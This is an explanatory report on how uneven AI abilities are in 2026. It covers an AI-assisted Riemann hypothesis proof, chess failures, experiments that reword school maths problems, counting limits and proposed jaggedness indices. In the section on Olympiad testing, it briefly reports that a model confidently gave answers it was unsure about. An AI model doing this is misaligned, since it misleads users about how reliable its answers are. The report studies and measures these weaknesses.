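By November 2026 the Olympiad was no longer a good measure of what AI could do in mathematics. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) explains that the hypothesis concerns prime numbers, which thin out irregularly as numbers grow. Mathematicians already had a formula that estimates how many primes lie below a given number, and the hypothesis sets a much tighter limit on how far the true count can differ from that estimate.

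Alpöge released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean code. The next day, the Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative, which support Lean and its library of mathematics, endorsed the proof. There is no version that a person can read. Romero (2026) reported in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge's attempt to produce one ran past 250,000 pages, and that he called the result an "unreadable travesty of slop".

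In August, Anthropic described an earlier attempt on the Riemann hypothesis in which Claude failed but made progress on a related problem. The hypothesis says that certain zeros of a function Riemann studied all lie on one line. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of them do, and Claude raised the figure to 67.2%. In September, OpenAI's internal model solved another of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, on the equations that describe moving fluids, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported an October proof of a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, which human experts had worked through and understood.

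In February, Hassabis contrasted AI's elementary errors with its ability to solve problems set for gifted teenagers. By November, he could have cited its part in solving a problem that professional mathematicians had failed to solve for 167 years. The November proof was a joint effort. Alpöge steered the search from a simpler setting towards one where two ideas might work together, and he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof does not address another of Hassabis's complaints. In *Dædalus*, he said that current AI could not have come up with a conjecture such as the Riemann hypothesis, and that posing such a question was much harder than solving one.

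The proof also doesn't show how often Claude makes mistakes. *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026) explains that Lean checks whether each step follows from what came before. Claude could have written many false steps, and none would have remained in the finished code. Formal checking makes the result trustworthy by removing the kind of errors Hassabis was complaining about.

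### Chess

General-purpose models have done badly at chess. Hassabis, who had watched Gemini play moves it had just identified as blunders, said in *Dædalus* that language models "can't even play chess to an amateur level" and cannot learn a new game. He was criticizing models that are supposed to be able to do anything, not dedicated chess programs.

Game Arena, the site he discussed on Google's developer podcast, tests such models directly. Kaggle, a Google subsidiary that hosts data-science competitions, opened it in August 2025 with a three-day chess tournament between eight language models. Each model received the position as text and had to reply with a move, without help from a chess program. After an illegal move, the model had up to three more tries, and it lost the game if those were also illegal. OpenAI's o3 won the final against xAI's Grok 4 by four games to none. Moonshot's Kimi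 K2 went out in the first round because it repeatedly failed to find a legal move.

Illegal moves are more revealing than weak ones because any of these models could have recited the rules of chess, and a child who has learned the rules seldom breaks them. A model that can state how a bishop moves but moves it through a pawn has probably failed to track where the pieces are. Errors in the elementary sums show a similar gap between knowledge and performance.

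Whether the complaint still holds is less certain. The tournament supports it for the models of mid-2025, and Hassabis was still calling the leading models poor at games in April 2026, but neither is good evidence about later models. In Olympiad mathematics, public models went from less than 40% to full marks in a year, so their chess may well have improved too. Kaggle also rates models by their results against one another, but a high rating does not settle the question, because a model can beat other weak players and still be weak. Testing Hassabis's claim would require playing the newest models against human amateurs or chess programs of known strength.

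### Peak ability and everyday mistakes

The Olympiad is a good test of peak ability. Its problems are new each year, so a model cannot have memorised the answers. The time limit is fixed, and graders require a complete argument, so a lucky guess is not enough. A system that scores the full 42 points can solve hard problems it has never seen.

The Olympiad has only six problems, none of them easy, and each appears only once, in one wording. A system that makes a mistake on one task in twenty, whatever the task, would still get all six right about 74% of the time, so a perfect score is compatible with an error rate that would frustrate anyone using the system for their accounts. Chess is less forgiving, because a player with the same chance of a serious blunder on each move would get through forty moves without one only about 13% of the time. This may partly explain why models could do very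 well in one contest and very badly in the other.

Contest systems may also make fewer careless errors than everyday ones. When Deep Think compares several lines of reasoning before it answers, it has a chance to discard an error in one of them. A chatbot asked for a quick answer may give only one line of reasoning, with any errors it contains.

Olympiad graders also do not assess whether a model recognizes its own uncertainty. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 reports testing the model on the 2026 Olympiad problems. The same document describes "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure about.

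## Experiments that reword elementary questions

To test the other half of Hassabis's example, the mistakes in elementary maths, researchers need easy questions, several versions of each, and enough answers to calculate an error rate.

### The famous failures

The best-known evidence is anecdotal. Karpathy introduced his phrase with the example of a model that ranked 9.11 above 9.9. Another popular example was the question of how many times the letter r appears in "strawberry". By late 2025 the leading models correctly answered three when asked directly. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) includes screenshots from 16 November 2025 in which ChatGPT 5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini still gave wrong answers to slight variations of the question. Gemini, for instance, answered incorrectly when the user misspelled the word with an extra r and added a parenthesis. The paper also offers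 screenshots from January 2026 as evidence that developers had trained recent models on the strawberry question itself. If they had, a correct answer to it is weak evidence that a model can count letters in general. *CharBench* (2025) tested models on four kinds of question about single letters, of which counting a letter was the easiest. The best model, GPT-4o, averaged 70.73% across the test.

In early 2026, chatbots famously failed a common-sense question. According to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026), a Mastodon user named Kevin told four chatbots that he wanted to wash his car at a car wash 50 metres away and asked whether to walk or drive. Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral all recommended walking, which would have left the car at home. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) shows Gemini and DeepSeek making the same mistake.

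A single failure shows that an error is possible but not how often it occurs, because people post the failures and ignore the successes. It also doesn't show that the wording caused the error, since the same question might get a correct answer a minute later.

The text around a question can also affect whether a model answers it correctly. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) describes an experiment that asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 the car-wash question twenty times in each of three settings. Given only a short set of reasoning instructions, the model answered correctly all twenty times, and all one hundred times in a follow-up. With the same instructions inside two longer prompts, it answered correctly six times out of twenty for one prompt and never for the other. People who each tested only one setting could therefore accurately report that the model always, sometimes or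 never fails.

### How a rewording experiment works

Most of these experiments start from GSM8K, a public collection of more than 8,000 school word problems that need only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. The researcher turns a problem into a template by replacing its names and numbers with blanks. Mondorf, Bell and colleagues (2026), in *LPDS*, print a typical template about a cook. Filled in one way, it reads:

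*Sophia can peel 6 onions a minute and sauté 30 onions in 10 minutes. How long will it take her to peel and sauté 90 onions?*

Peeling takes 90 ÷ 6 = 15 minutes. Sautéing takes three batches of 10 minutes each, or 30 minutes, so the answer is 45 minutes. If Claire peels 8 shrimps a minute, sautés 40 in 15 minutes and has 160 to cook, the steps are the same and the answer is 80 minutes. The template also contains rules to keep the problem sensible, such as requiring the total to divide evenly by both the peeling rate and the batch size.

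The researcher then fills in the template many times and compares the model's accuracy on the new versions with its accuracy on the original. A large drop suggests that the model had memorised the original or relied on its surface details. Some experiments instead paraphrase the whole problem but keep the numbers. Others add a clause that should not affect the answer, such as a remark that five of the onions are small.

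Two controls make the result much easier to interpret. Asking the unchanged question several times shows how often the answer varies without rewording. Giving the same versions to people matters because Hassabis's claim compares AI with people, and irrelevant details can hurt their performance too. *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 1998 study by Harp and Mayer in which interesting but irrelevant details in a lesson reduced how much people recalled and how well they solved problems afterwards. The 2026 paper leaves its own comparison with people to future work.

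### GSM-Symbolic

The best-known rewording experiment is *GSM-Symbolic* (October 2024), by Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, most of them at Apple. They made a template from each of 100 GSM8K problems and generated 50 questions from each template. The resulting 5,000 questions formed 50 versions of the same 100-question test, which they gave to 25 models.

Scores varied from one version of the test to the next. The gap between the best and worst versions was more than 12 percentage points for Google's small model Gemma2-9B and about 15 for Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini. Most models also did better on the original questions than on a typical new version, perhaps because the originals had leaked into their training data. Changing the names lowered scores less than changing the numbers did. For GPT-4o, one of the strongest models in the experiment, the overall drop was negligible.

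Adding irrelevant clauses lowered accuracy far more. It fell for every model, by more than 65% in the worst case. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models were matching patterns from their training data and could not reason formally.

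School problems rarely include a number for no reason, so a reader might suppose that the small kiwis don't count. A model that leaves them out may therefore have misunderstood the question rather than made an arithmetic error. The experiment provides some evidence against this explanation. The researchers showed models eight worked examples in which the right approach was to ignore a remark of this kind. If the models had only misunderstood the convention, the examples should have corrected them. Llama-3-8B did no better with the examples, and Phi-3 did slightly worse. But some of the weaker models improved a great deal when shown eight solved variants of the same problem, so this explanation may hold for some models.

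A more recent example shows how hard it is to decide what counts as an error. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) uses a problem in which Grace weighs 125 pounds and Alex weighs 2 pounds less than 4 times as much, so Alex weighs 498 pounds and together they weigh 623. The researchers added a note in brackets giving Alex's recorded weight as 497. Over ten tries each, Gemini 3.1 Pro switched to 622 every time, GPT-5.5 nine times and Claude Opus 4.7 three times. All three models detected the contradiction, but GPT-5.5 and Gemini usually treated the note as a correction to the data, while Claude usually kept to the stated relation. A person might do either, because the note changed the problem itself.

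The part of GSM-Symbolic that altered only names and numbers has held up less well. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran it on 20 of the original models, using a statistical method that accounts for some problems being harder than others. They found a statistically significant change in accuracy for only eight. They also found that the new versions contained larger numbers than the originals, although the 2024 paper had said that the range did not increase significantly. After they accounted for the larger numbers, the change was no longer significant for four of the eight models.

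A model that makes more mistakes on larger sums is weak at arithmetic, which is a different fault from being sensitive to wording. This weakness probably partly explains why changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names in 2024. The re-analysis used only 100 original questions, so it could easily miss a drop of a few points, and the lack of a significant effect in twelve models does not prove that they had none. Długosz and colleagues also left out OpenAI's models and the irrelevant clauses.

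Filling templates at random can also make a model look more reliable than it is, because the worst combinations may never come up. Mondorf and colleagues searched each template for the versions on which a given model would do worst. They tested seven open models from the Llama, Qwen and Phi families, and found performance drops up to five times as large as those from random sampling. Such a search shows how badly a model can do under unfavourable wording, while random sampling is a better guide to how often an ordinary user will see a failure.

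### Two models that both score 90%

A drop in average accuracy is a poor measure of inconsistency. Suppose a researcher asks two models 100 questions, each worded 10 ways, and both models answer 900 of the 1,000 versions correctly. Model A fails every wording of 10 questions, while Model B fails one wording of every question.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 90% | 90% |
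| Questions right in all 10 wordings | 90% | 0% |
| Questions right in at least one wording | 90% | 100% |
| Questions where the majority answer is right | 90% | 100% |

Only Model B answers inconsistently when questions are reworded. Asking Model B each question in several wordings and taking the most common answer would correct all of its mistakes but would not help Model A, which needs a different remedy.

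Random mistakes also lower the share of questions a model answers correctly in every wording. A model that got one answer in ten wrong purely by chance would answer all 10 wordings correctly for only about 35% of questions (0.9^10). It would score the same 35% if the researcher asked one wording ten times. Researchers therefore need the repeated-question control when they use this measure, and scores from studies with different numbers of wordings aren't comparable.

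Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, define all four of these measures and apply them to 13 models, including the GPT-4.1 family and open models from Meta and Alibaba. For elementary mathematics they paraphrased 989 GSM8K problems without changing the numbers. These are the results for some of the stronger models:

| Model | Original wording | Average over all wordings | Majority answer |
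|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 94.0% | 89.7% | 93.6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 94.9% | 89.6% | 93.5% |
| GPT-4o | 94.0% | 89.2% | 93.2% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 94.2% | 88.9% | 92.4% |

These models look more like Model B than Model A. Paraphrasing lowers scores by four to five points on average, but taking the majority answer across wordings recovers most of the loss, so many of the errors must occur on a minority of the wordings. Across all 13 models and four sets of questions, two of them factual, as many as 47% of questions received conflicting answers.

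Some of the drop may come from bad paraphrases. When people checked about 1,250 of them, they agreed that the two versions asked exactly the same thing in 92% to 98% of cases, depending on the question set. The remaining few per cent is about as large as the drop itself, though Faghih and colleagues report that stricter checking left their conclusions unchanged. Chance may also account for some of the drop. Faghih and colleagues set the models to choose the most likely next token every time, which should remove the randomness. But company-hosted models can still give different answers on that setting, as Dai and Fan (2026) found when they gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the same counting test five times for *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*.

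The pattern also appears outside mathematics. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) tested models on multiple-choice questions, each in its original wording and five paraphrases. On average, the models' answers changed between wordings for 15% to 30% of the questions.

### Stronger models on the same 100 problems

Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, reused the 100 problems behind GSM-Symbolic. She produced 4,473 altered versions and gave them to four models: OpenAI's o4-mini (which reasons before it answers) and older GPT-4o mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and Microsoft's small Phi-4-mini. She also gave each model every original problem three times. The scores below are accuracy rates weighted toward the heavily altered versions.

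| Change to the problem | Versions | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini | Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 98.0% | 94.3% | 89.3% | 72.3% |
| Paraphrase | 573 | 96.5% | 91.7% | 86.7% | 68.5% |
| Misspellings and noise | 751 | 98.9% | 93.5% | 85.3% | 47.2% |
| New layout | 818 | 98.5% | 94.6% | 81.2% | 73.2% |
| Irrelevant sentences | 605 | 96.6% | 94.7% | 68.3% | 72.9% |
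| Longer background text | 737 | 99.0% | 93.4% | 64.8% | 77.6% |
| Conflicting instructions | 600 | 87.1% | 74.0% | 69.2% | 56.1% |

o4-mini's score fell by 1.5 points when the questions were paraphrased, or roughly nine answers out of 573, which could easily be chance. Adding irrelevant sentences lowered its score by about as much and did not lower Gemini's, but GPT-4o mini lost 21 points. Neither o4-mini nor Gemini came close to the large drops of 2024, although the added sentences were also less misleading. A second model had to confirm that each one was irrelevant, while Mirzadeh and colleagues wrote theirs to seem relevant.

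Performance fell further when the question included conflicting instructions, such as to ignore the problem or use the wrong operation. But a model that followed these may have understood the sum and misjudged whose instructions to follow.

Golsefid also altered some problems so that they had no answer. The models flagged 92% to 95% of the problems that lacked essential information. When the premise was impossible, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini objected to only 7% to 8% of the problems, and otherwise did the arithmetic and returned a number. Phi-4-mini, the weakest model, objected to 47%. The test asked for a numerical answer in a fixed format, which may have discouraged objections, but the models objected to missing information despite the same request. A schoolchild might well do the sum too, since pupils expect a problem to have an answer. The test had no human control group,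 so it can't show whether this fault is peculiar to AI.

### Longer thinking and calculators

Rewording experiments give only mixed support to Hassabis's idea that models should spend their thinking time on checking their work and calling tools.

Reasoning models make fewer mistakes overall, but they aren't necessarily better at ignoring a distraction. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) tested 38 models on 60 tasks from a graduate economics exam, with and without an irrelevant passage. The passage lowered accuracy by about as much for models that reason by default as for models that cannot reason at length. Graduate economics is not elementary, but the finding suggests that o4-mini's steady accuracy on school problems may be due as much to the problems being easy for it as to its reasoning before it answers.

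When Długosz and colleagues had models write a short program for a computer to run, larger numbers no longer made a significant difference to accuracy. For one small model, phi-2, the whole drop on reworded problems disappeared. But running code fixes only errors of calculation, so a program that wrongly subtracts the five small kiwis will still return 185. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) compared ordinary written reasoning with two ways of running code on 1,000 GSM-Symbolic problems. Accuracy fell least with written reasoning when the problems changed, though the differences were not statistically significant.

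Models can also carry an early mistake through their reasoning. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers planted mathematical errors in the intermediate steps of solutions and had models continue from those steps. Accuracy fell by 18% on average and by 7% for GPT-5.2. GPT-4o mini often accepted the false number and used it in later steps.

### The size at which a model first errs

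Average accuracy can hide a failure on a very small problem. *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (Sato, 2026) proposes a stricter measure, the zero-error horizon. A researcher tests every problem of size one, then every problem of size two, and so on until the model makes a mistake. The horizon is the last size with no mistakes.

For multiplication, size means the larger of the two numbers. GPT-5.2's horizon was 126, meaning it answered all 15,876 products up to 126 × 126 correctly. It gave 127 × 82 as 10,314, but the answer is 10,414. On other tasks, it failed at much smaller sizes. It could tell whether the number of ones was odd or even in every string of zeros and ones up to four digits long, but it got 11000 wrong. It also judged a string of 11 brackets to be balanced, which is impossible because 11 is odd.

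These tests required an immediate answer, without written working or tools. Few people could multiply 127 by 82 at a glance, so that error hardly counts against GPT-5.2. The errors with 11000 and the brackets are harder to excuse. In January 2026 Sato also tried the bracket question in ChatGPT's web interface with GPT-5.2's reasoning mode on, and the model often failed there too.

The horizon measures the worst case, because a single wrong answer ends it. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B got 98.6% of the products up to 99 × 99 right, but its horizon was 42. The horizon also depends on how the prompt is written. Qwen2.5-14B had a horizon of 26 when the prompt included the instruction "Answer with only the integer" and used an asterisk as the multiplication sign, and 43 when the prompt used a slightly different instruction and an x. A model with a calculator could in principle multiply without limit,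 but Sato points out that it might not use the calculator for a multiplication that looks easy.

### How often the newest models fail

The best models of late 2026 very probably still make elementary mistakes, but seldom on clearly worded school problems. None of the experiments in this section tested the leading models released that autumn, so those models' exact error rate is unknown. The nearest figures are for somewhat older models in *Fragile Thoughts*, where Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash scored between 97% and 100% before the researchers tampered with their reasoning.

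Newer models have probably improved on that. But even at one error per thousand, someone who asked 50 easy questions a day would get a wrong answer about every three weeks, which would be often enough for new anecdotes to keep appearing.

Failures at counting long rows of identical items, however, are frequent and recent. Dai and Fan gave 205 models a row of one repeated letter, separated by commas, and asked them to count the letters. They lengthened the row one letter at a time and recorded each model's limit, the length beyond which it was wrong more often than right. The median limit was 50 letters, and no model whose limit they could find got past 627. Claude Fable 5, a predecessor of the model Mollick tried in November, counted almost perfectly up to 317 letters, then went from success to failure over a narrow range of lengths. The limit was 179 for Claude Opus 5 and 96 for GPT-5.6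 Sol, although both belong to model families that do very well at Olympiad mathematics.

The way the row was written made a great difference to some models and almost none to others. These are the limits for the same letter with two different separators:

| Model | Commas | Section signs (§) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, reasoning off | 370 | 42 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 351 | 349 |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | 189 | 31 |
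| Claude Haiku 4.5, reasoning off | 132 | 128 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, reasoning on | 115 | 29 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, reasoning on | 89 | 19 |

Two runs of the same test on one model can differ by 20% to 30%, but most of the drops in the table are far larger. This result fits Hassabis's complaint better than any other on recent models, because a trivial change in presentation makes a model fail a task it had done correctly, even though anyone who can count would see the two versions as identical.

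Longer reasoning did not help on the whole. Dai and Fan compared 77 models with reasoning switched on and off. The median change in the limit was zero, although reasoning typically used 224 times as many tokens. Gemini 3.7 Flash, which reasons before it answers, gave 47 wrong answers beyond its limit, and 32 of them were exactly 100 too low.

A person with enough patience could count the letters in a row of any length by ticking them off with a pencil. A model using a computer program should also be able to count them, but it first has to copy the row into the program. When Dai and Fan asked two models only to copy the row, both began to make mistakes after a few hundred letters.

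## Measurements of how uneven a model's abilities are

To measure how uneven a model's abilities are, a researcher has to convert its scores on different tests to a common scale, because some tests are harder than others. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, scored 13.2 out of 15 on a difficult mathematics contest and 41% on a test of visual puzzles, but the gap may only mean that the puzzles are harder. Hassabis was comparing AI with people, so the obvious scale is how well people do on the same tests.

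### The jaggedness index

Three weeks before Hassabis spoke in New Delhi, nine researchers at his company published a way to measure how uneven a model's abilities are. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) proposes scoring a model against people on a fixed set of tasks and expressing the spread of those scores as a single number, the jaggedness index, or J.

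Morris and colleagues describe three ways to choose the tasks. The first is to test cognitive abilities such as memory and reasoning. Psychologists have short, well-studied lists of these, but a high score on a memory test may not mean that a model can do useful work, and a list drawn up for humans will miss any ability that only machines have. The second is to test practical skills such as writing and coding. Users can interpret these more easily, but there are far too many to test (a European catalogue of professional skills has about 14,000), and any shorter list is partly arbitrary. The third is to use the tasks people already use AI for. That might suit policymakers best, but the mix of tasks varies by country and over time, so the results would always lag behind current use.

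The method compares a model with the average of a group of people, because individual people's abilities are uneven too. The group can be ordinary adults or experts in the task. A model counts as smooth if the same tasks are easy and hard for it as for people, whether it is better or worse than them overall.

The researcher calculates a z-score for each task by subtracting the human average from the model's score and dividing by the human standard deviation, which measures how much people's scores vary. A model that matches the average person has a z-score of 0, and if human scores follow a bell curve, a model with a z-score of 2 beats about 98% of people. On some tasks a model may be so far ahead of people that its z-score would outweigh all the others, so Morris and colleagues suggest clipping z-scores, for example by counting anything above 3 as 3 and anything below −3 as −3.

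J is the standard deviation of the clipped z-scores:

J = √( ((z₁ − m)² + (z₂ − m)² + … + (z_N − m)²) / N )

N is the number of tasks and m is the mean of the z-scores. With clipping at 3, J ranges from 0, for a perfectly smooth model, to 3.

Morris and colleagues use two tests as an example. AIME 2025 is a 15-question American mathematics contest for strong school students. ARC-AGI-1 is a set of puzzles that require working out a rule from a few patterns of coloured squares.

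| Model | Test | Human average | Human standard deviation | Model's score | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | AIME 2025 | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 | 1.99 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | ARC-AGI-1 | 64.2% | 22.8% | 41% | −1.02 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | AIME 2025 | 6.24 | 3.5 | 14.25 | 2.29 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | ARC-AGI-1 | 64.2% | 22.8% | 75% | 0.47 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro's z-scores are (13.20 − 6.24) / 3.5 = 1.99 on the mathematics and (41 − 64.2) / 22.8 = −1.02 on the visual puzzles. Their mean is 0.49, and each lies about 1.50 from it, so J is 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro's z-scores have a mean of 1.38, and each lies 0.91 from it, so J is 0.91. With only two tasks, J is always half the gap between the z-scores. J fell by about 0.60 from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro because Gemini improved much more on the puzzles than on the mathematics.

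Two tests cannot establish that Gemini's abilities as a whole became more even. Morris and colleagues used them only to illustrate the method and left real measurements to later research. The example also shows how much J depends on the researcher's choices.

One of those choices is the comparison group. The people who sat AIME were unusually good at mathematics, and Morris and colleagues call them experts. Few ordinary adults could answer many of the questions, so if the models were compared with them instead, both models' mathematics scores would probably reach the limit of 3. J would then be about 2.01 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.26 for Gemini 3 Pro.

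The choice of test can affect J even more. Harvey (2026) reported in *Every AI Model Fails This New Intelligence Test* that leading models scored under 1% on ARC-AGI-3, a later test from the same series, when it launched in March 2026, while people scored 100%. If a model had Gemini 3 Pro's mathematics score and the minimum score of −3 on the other test, its J would be about 2.64, nearly three times the published figure.

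The number of tests of each kind also changes the result. If Gemini 2.5 Pro took two more mathematics tests and got the same z-score on both as on the first, its J would fall from 1.50 to 1.30, although its abilities would be just as uneven. Even a model with perfect scores on the original two tests would have a J of about 0.47 rather than zero. Its z-scores would be 2.50 in mathematics and 1.57 on the puzzles, because the average person is closer to full marks on the puzzles, relative to how much people's scores vary.

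A lower J is not necessarily better, either. Gemini 2.5 Pro would have a J of zero if it scored only 2.7 out of 15 in mathematics, because it would then be equally bad at both tests. J also doesn't depend on which tasks a model is good at. A model that is persuasive but careless with facts could have the same J as one that is good at hacking but easy to trick into breaking its rules, and the two could pose quite different risks. Morris and colleagues therefore recommend looking at the full profile of z-scores as well.

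J also describes a model at one size and one setting. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) lists other irregularities that researchers have found, such as larger models doing worse than smaller ones on some benchmarks, and accuracy falling when a model spends more effort on reasoning. To detect these, a researcher would have to measure the profile at different sizes or settings.

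### Ten domains of ability

A much broader profile had already appeared in October 2025. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, based it on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists developed from decades of test results. They divided the abilities of a well-educated adult into ten domains worth ten points each, and wrote tasks for each domain that anyone can give to a model and grade by hand. They reported these scores:

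| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The most striking result is the zero for storing long-term memories. In typical tasks, a model must recall an address the user mentioned earlier that day, or the main conflict in a film it watched the previous weekend. This weakness is close to the first gap Hassabis named in New Delhi, the inability to keep learning after release. Within other domains, neither model earned any of the four points for avoiding hallucinations, and GPT-5 earned neither of the two points for visual reasoning, which includes mentally rotating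 shapes.

Some of the zeros reflect slowness rather than error. One speed task is to choose quickly between 5.11 and 5.9, almost the same question that prompted Karpathy's post about jagged intelligence. Neither model scored any points on that kind of task, but Hendrycks and colleagues say the models lost speed points because they handled images and sound slowly or not at all, and because GPT-5 often took a long time to think.

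GPT-5's total was more than double GPT-4's, but the standard deviation of its ten domain scores was also slightly higher, at 3.1 compared with 2.7. This change is in the opposite direction from J in the Gemini example, though the standard deviation isn't a jaggedness index because the points aren't scaled by how much people vary. Whether models are becoming more even therefore depends partly on the measure.

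The ten-point limit also hides how far a model exceeds a well-educated adult in its strongest areas. GPT-5 got all ten points in mathematics for matching that level, and a model that solved every Olympiad problem would get the same score. The profile therefore shows a model's weaknesses better than it measures the gap between them and its strengths.

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a model's strengths can mask its weaknesses, which they call a "capability contortion". A model that cannot store memories can still answer questions about a long project if its software feeds it the whole record each time. This works for a while, but it takes a lot of computation and fails when a task builds up weeks of material. A model that misremembers facts can search for them, but a search engine does not give it a memory of its own experience. If a test allows such workarounds, a good score is weak evidence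 that the model has the underlying ability.

*A Definition of AGI* also warns that its total score can be misleading. A system could score 90% overall but zero for long-term memory, and this kind of amnesia would badly limit its usefulness. The equal weights are a judgement, and different weights would change the totals. The results are also old by the standards of the field. In August 2026 the paper's website still gave scores for only these two models.

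### Six newer models with similar profiles

A more recent study, *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026), profiled three Google models and three OpenAI models in August 2026. The researchers compare their approach to judging a high jumper. A coach who knows that a jumper can clear two metres can predict the result at any height, but a record of clearing 85% of past attempts is little use unless the coach also knows how high the bar was.

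To find out where the bar was, Prunty and colleagues assembled 19,535 questions from existing benchmarks and had two language models rate how heavily each question relied on various mental abilities, from 0 to 5. They merged abilities that the questions tended to require together, which left eight. A statistical model then worked backwards from each AI system's right and wrong answers to estimate its level in each ability. These are the averages over the six systems:

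| Ability | Estimated level | Accuracy on questions that need it |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic memory (facts and concepts) | 5.59 | 59.0% |
| Social cognition | 4.08 | 65.2% |
| Language | 4.02 | 58.8% |
| Information integration and control | 3.70 | 58.8% |
| Episodic memory (events) | 3.23 | 56.0% |
| Action planning and simulation | 1.99 | 57.3% |
| Instrumental reasoning | 1.22 | 56.8% |
| Object permanence (tracking things out of sight) | 0.29 | 45.8% |

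All six systems were strong in knowledge and language and weak in reasoning about actions and objects. Levels varied more between abilities than between systems. Gemini 3.1 Pro stood out for planning, with a level of 4.25 compared with 2.37 for the next best system, but it was still weak at tracking objects and reasoning about how to use them.

The estimated levels vary far more than the raw accuracy does. Most questions require several abilities at once, so a wrong answer doesn't show which one caused the failure. The statistical model estimates this on the assumption that the weakest relevant ability matters most. Prunty and colleagues tested the method on 20 simulated systems with known abilities and recovered their profiles well. But the simulated systems followed the model's assumptions, so the test cannot show whether real systems follow them too.

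Comparing one ability with another is also risky. A rating of 4 for one ability may not represent the same difficulty as a 4 for another, and no people took the test, so there are no human scores to put the ratings on a common scale. In Morris and colleagues' terms, these profiles therefore do not measure jaggedness. A human might also score higher for knowing facts than for tracking objects on these questions, most of which are text. The finding that the six systems resemble one another is more secure.

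### A plan for better tests

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, Google DeepMind, March 2026) proposes a plan that would address several of these problems. It would measure ten faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, executive functions (such as planning), problem solving, and social cognition. Each faculty needs several private tests that models cannot have seen in training. A representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education would take the same tests under the same conditions, and a model's profile would show the percentage of these adults it beat in each faculty.

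Burnell and colleagues charted imaginary models and published no scores for real ones, because many of the tests do not exist yet. They found large gaps in the available benchmarks for attention, learning, social cognition and metacognition (the ability to monitor and control one's own thinking). In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a Kaggle competition to build some of the missing tests. The gap in metacognition is especially relevant to Hassabis's account, because he blamed Gemini's chess blunders on poor introspection.

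Burnell and colleagues' plan to test the whole system, including any built-in tools, conflicts with Hendrycks and colleagues' view of workarounds. Burnell and colleagues include the tools because outsiders often cannot separate them from the model and nobody uses the model without them. They admit that this is a bit like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. Testing the whole system is the better guide to the mistakes users will meet, but finding out what the model itself lacks requires testing it without tools, because a calculator would hide weak arithmetic.

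### The general factor

Other research seems to contradict these findings. A model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on others, even in quite different subjects. Epoch AI compared how various benchmarks rank the same models and found a median correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship. Correlations were nearly as high between benchmarks of different kinds, such as mathematics and coding, as between benchmarks of the same kind. Epoch AI now combines 41 benchmarks into a single capability score.

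In 1904 Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on the rest, and he proposed a general intelligence factor, *g*, to explain this. Researchers look for such a factor with methods such as principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of test scores that accounts for the most variation between test-takers. In people, this sum, called the first principal component, typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation.

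For language models it can account for much more:

| Analysis | Benchmarks | Models | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krakauer | 5 | 19 | 90% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 10 | 156 | 75% |

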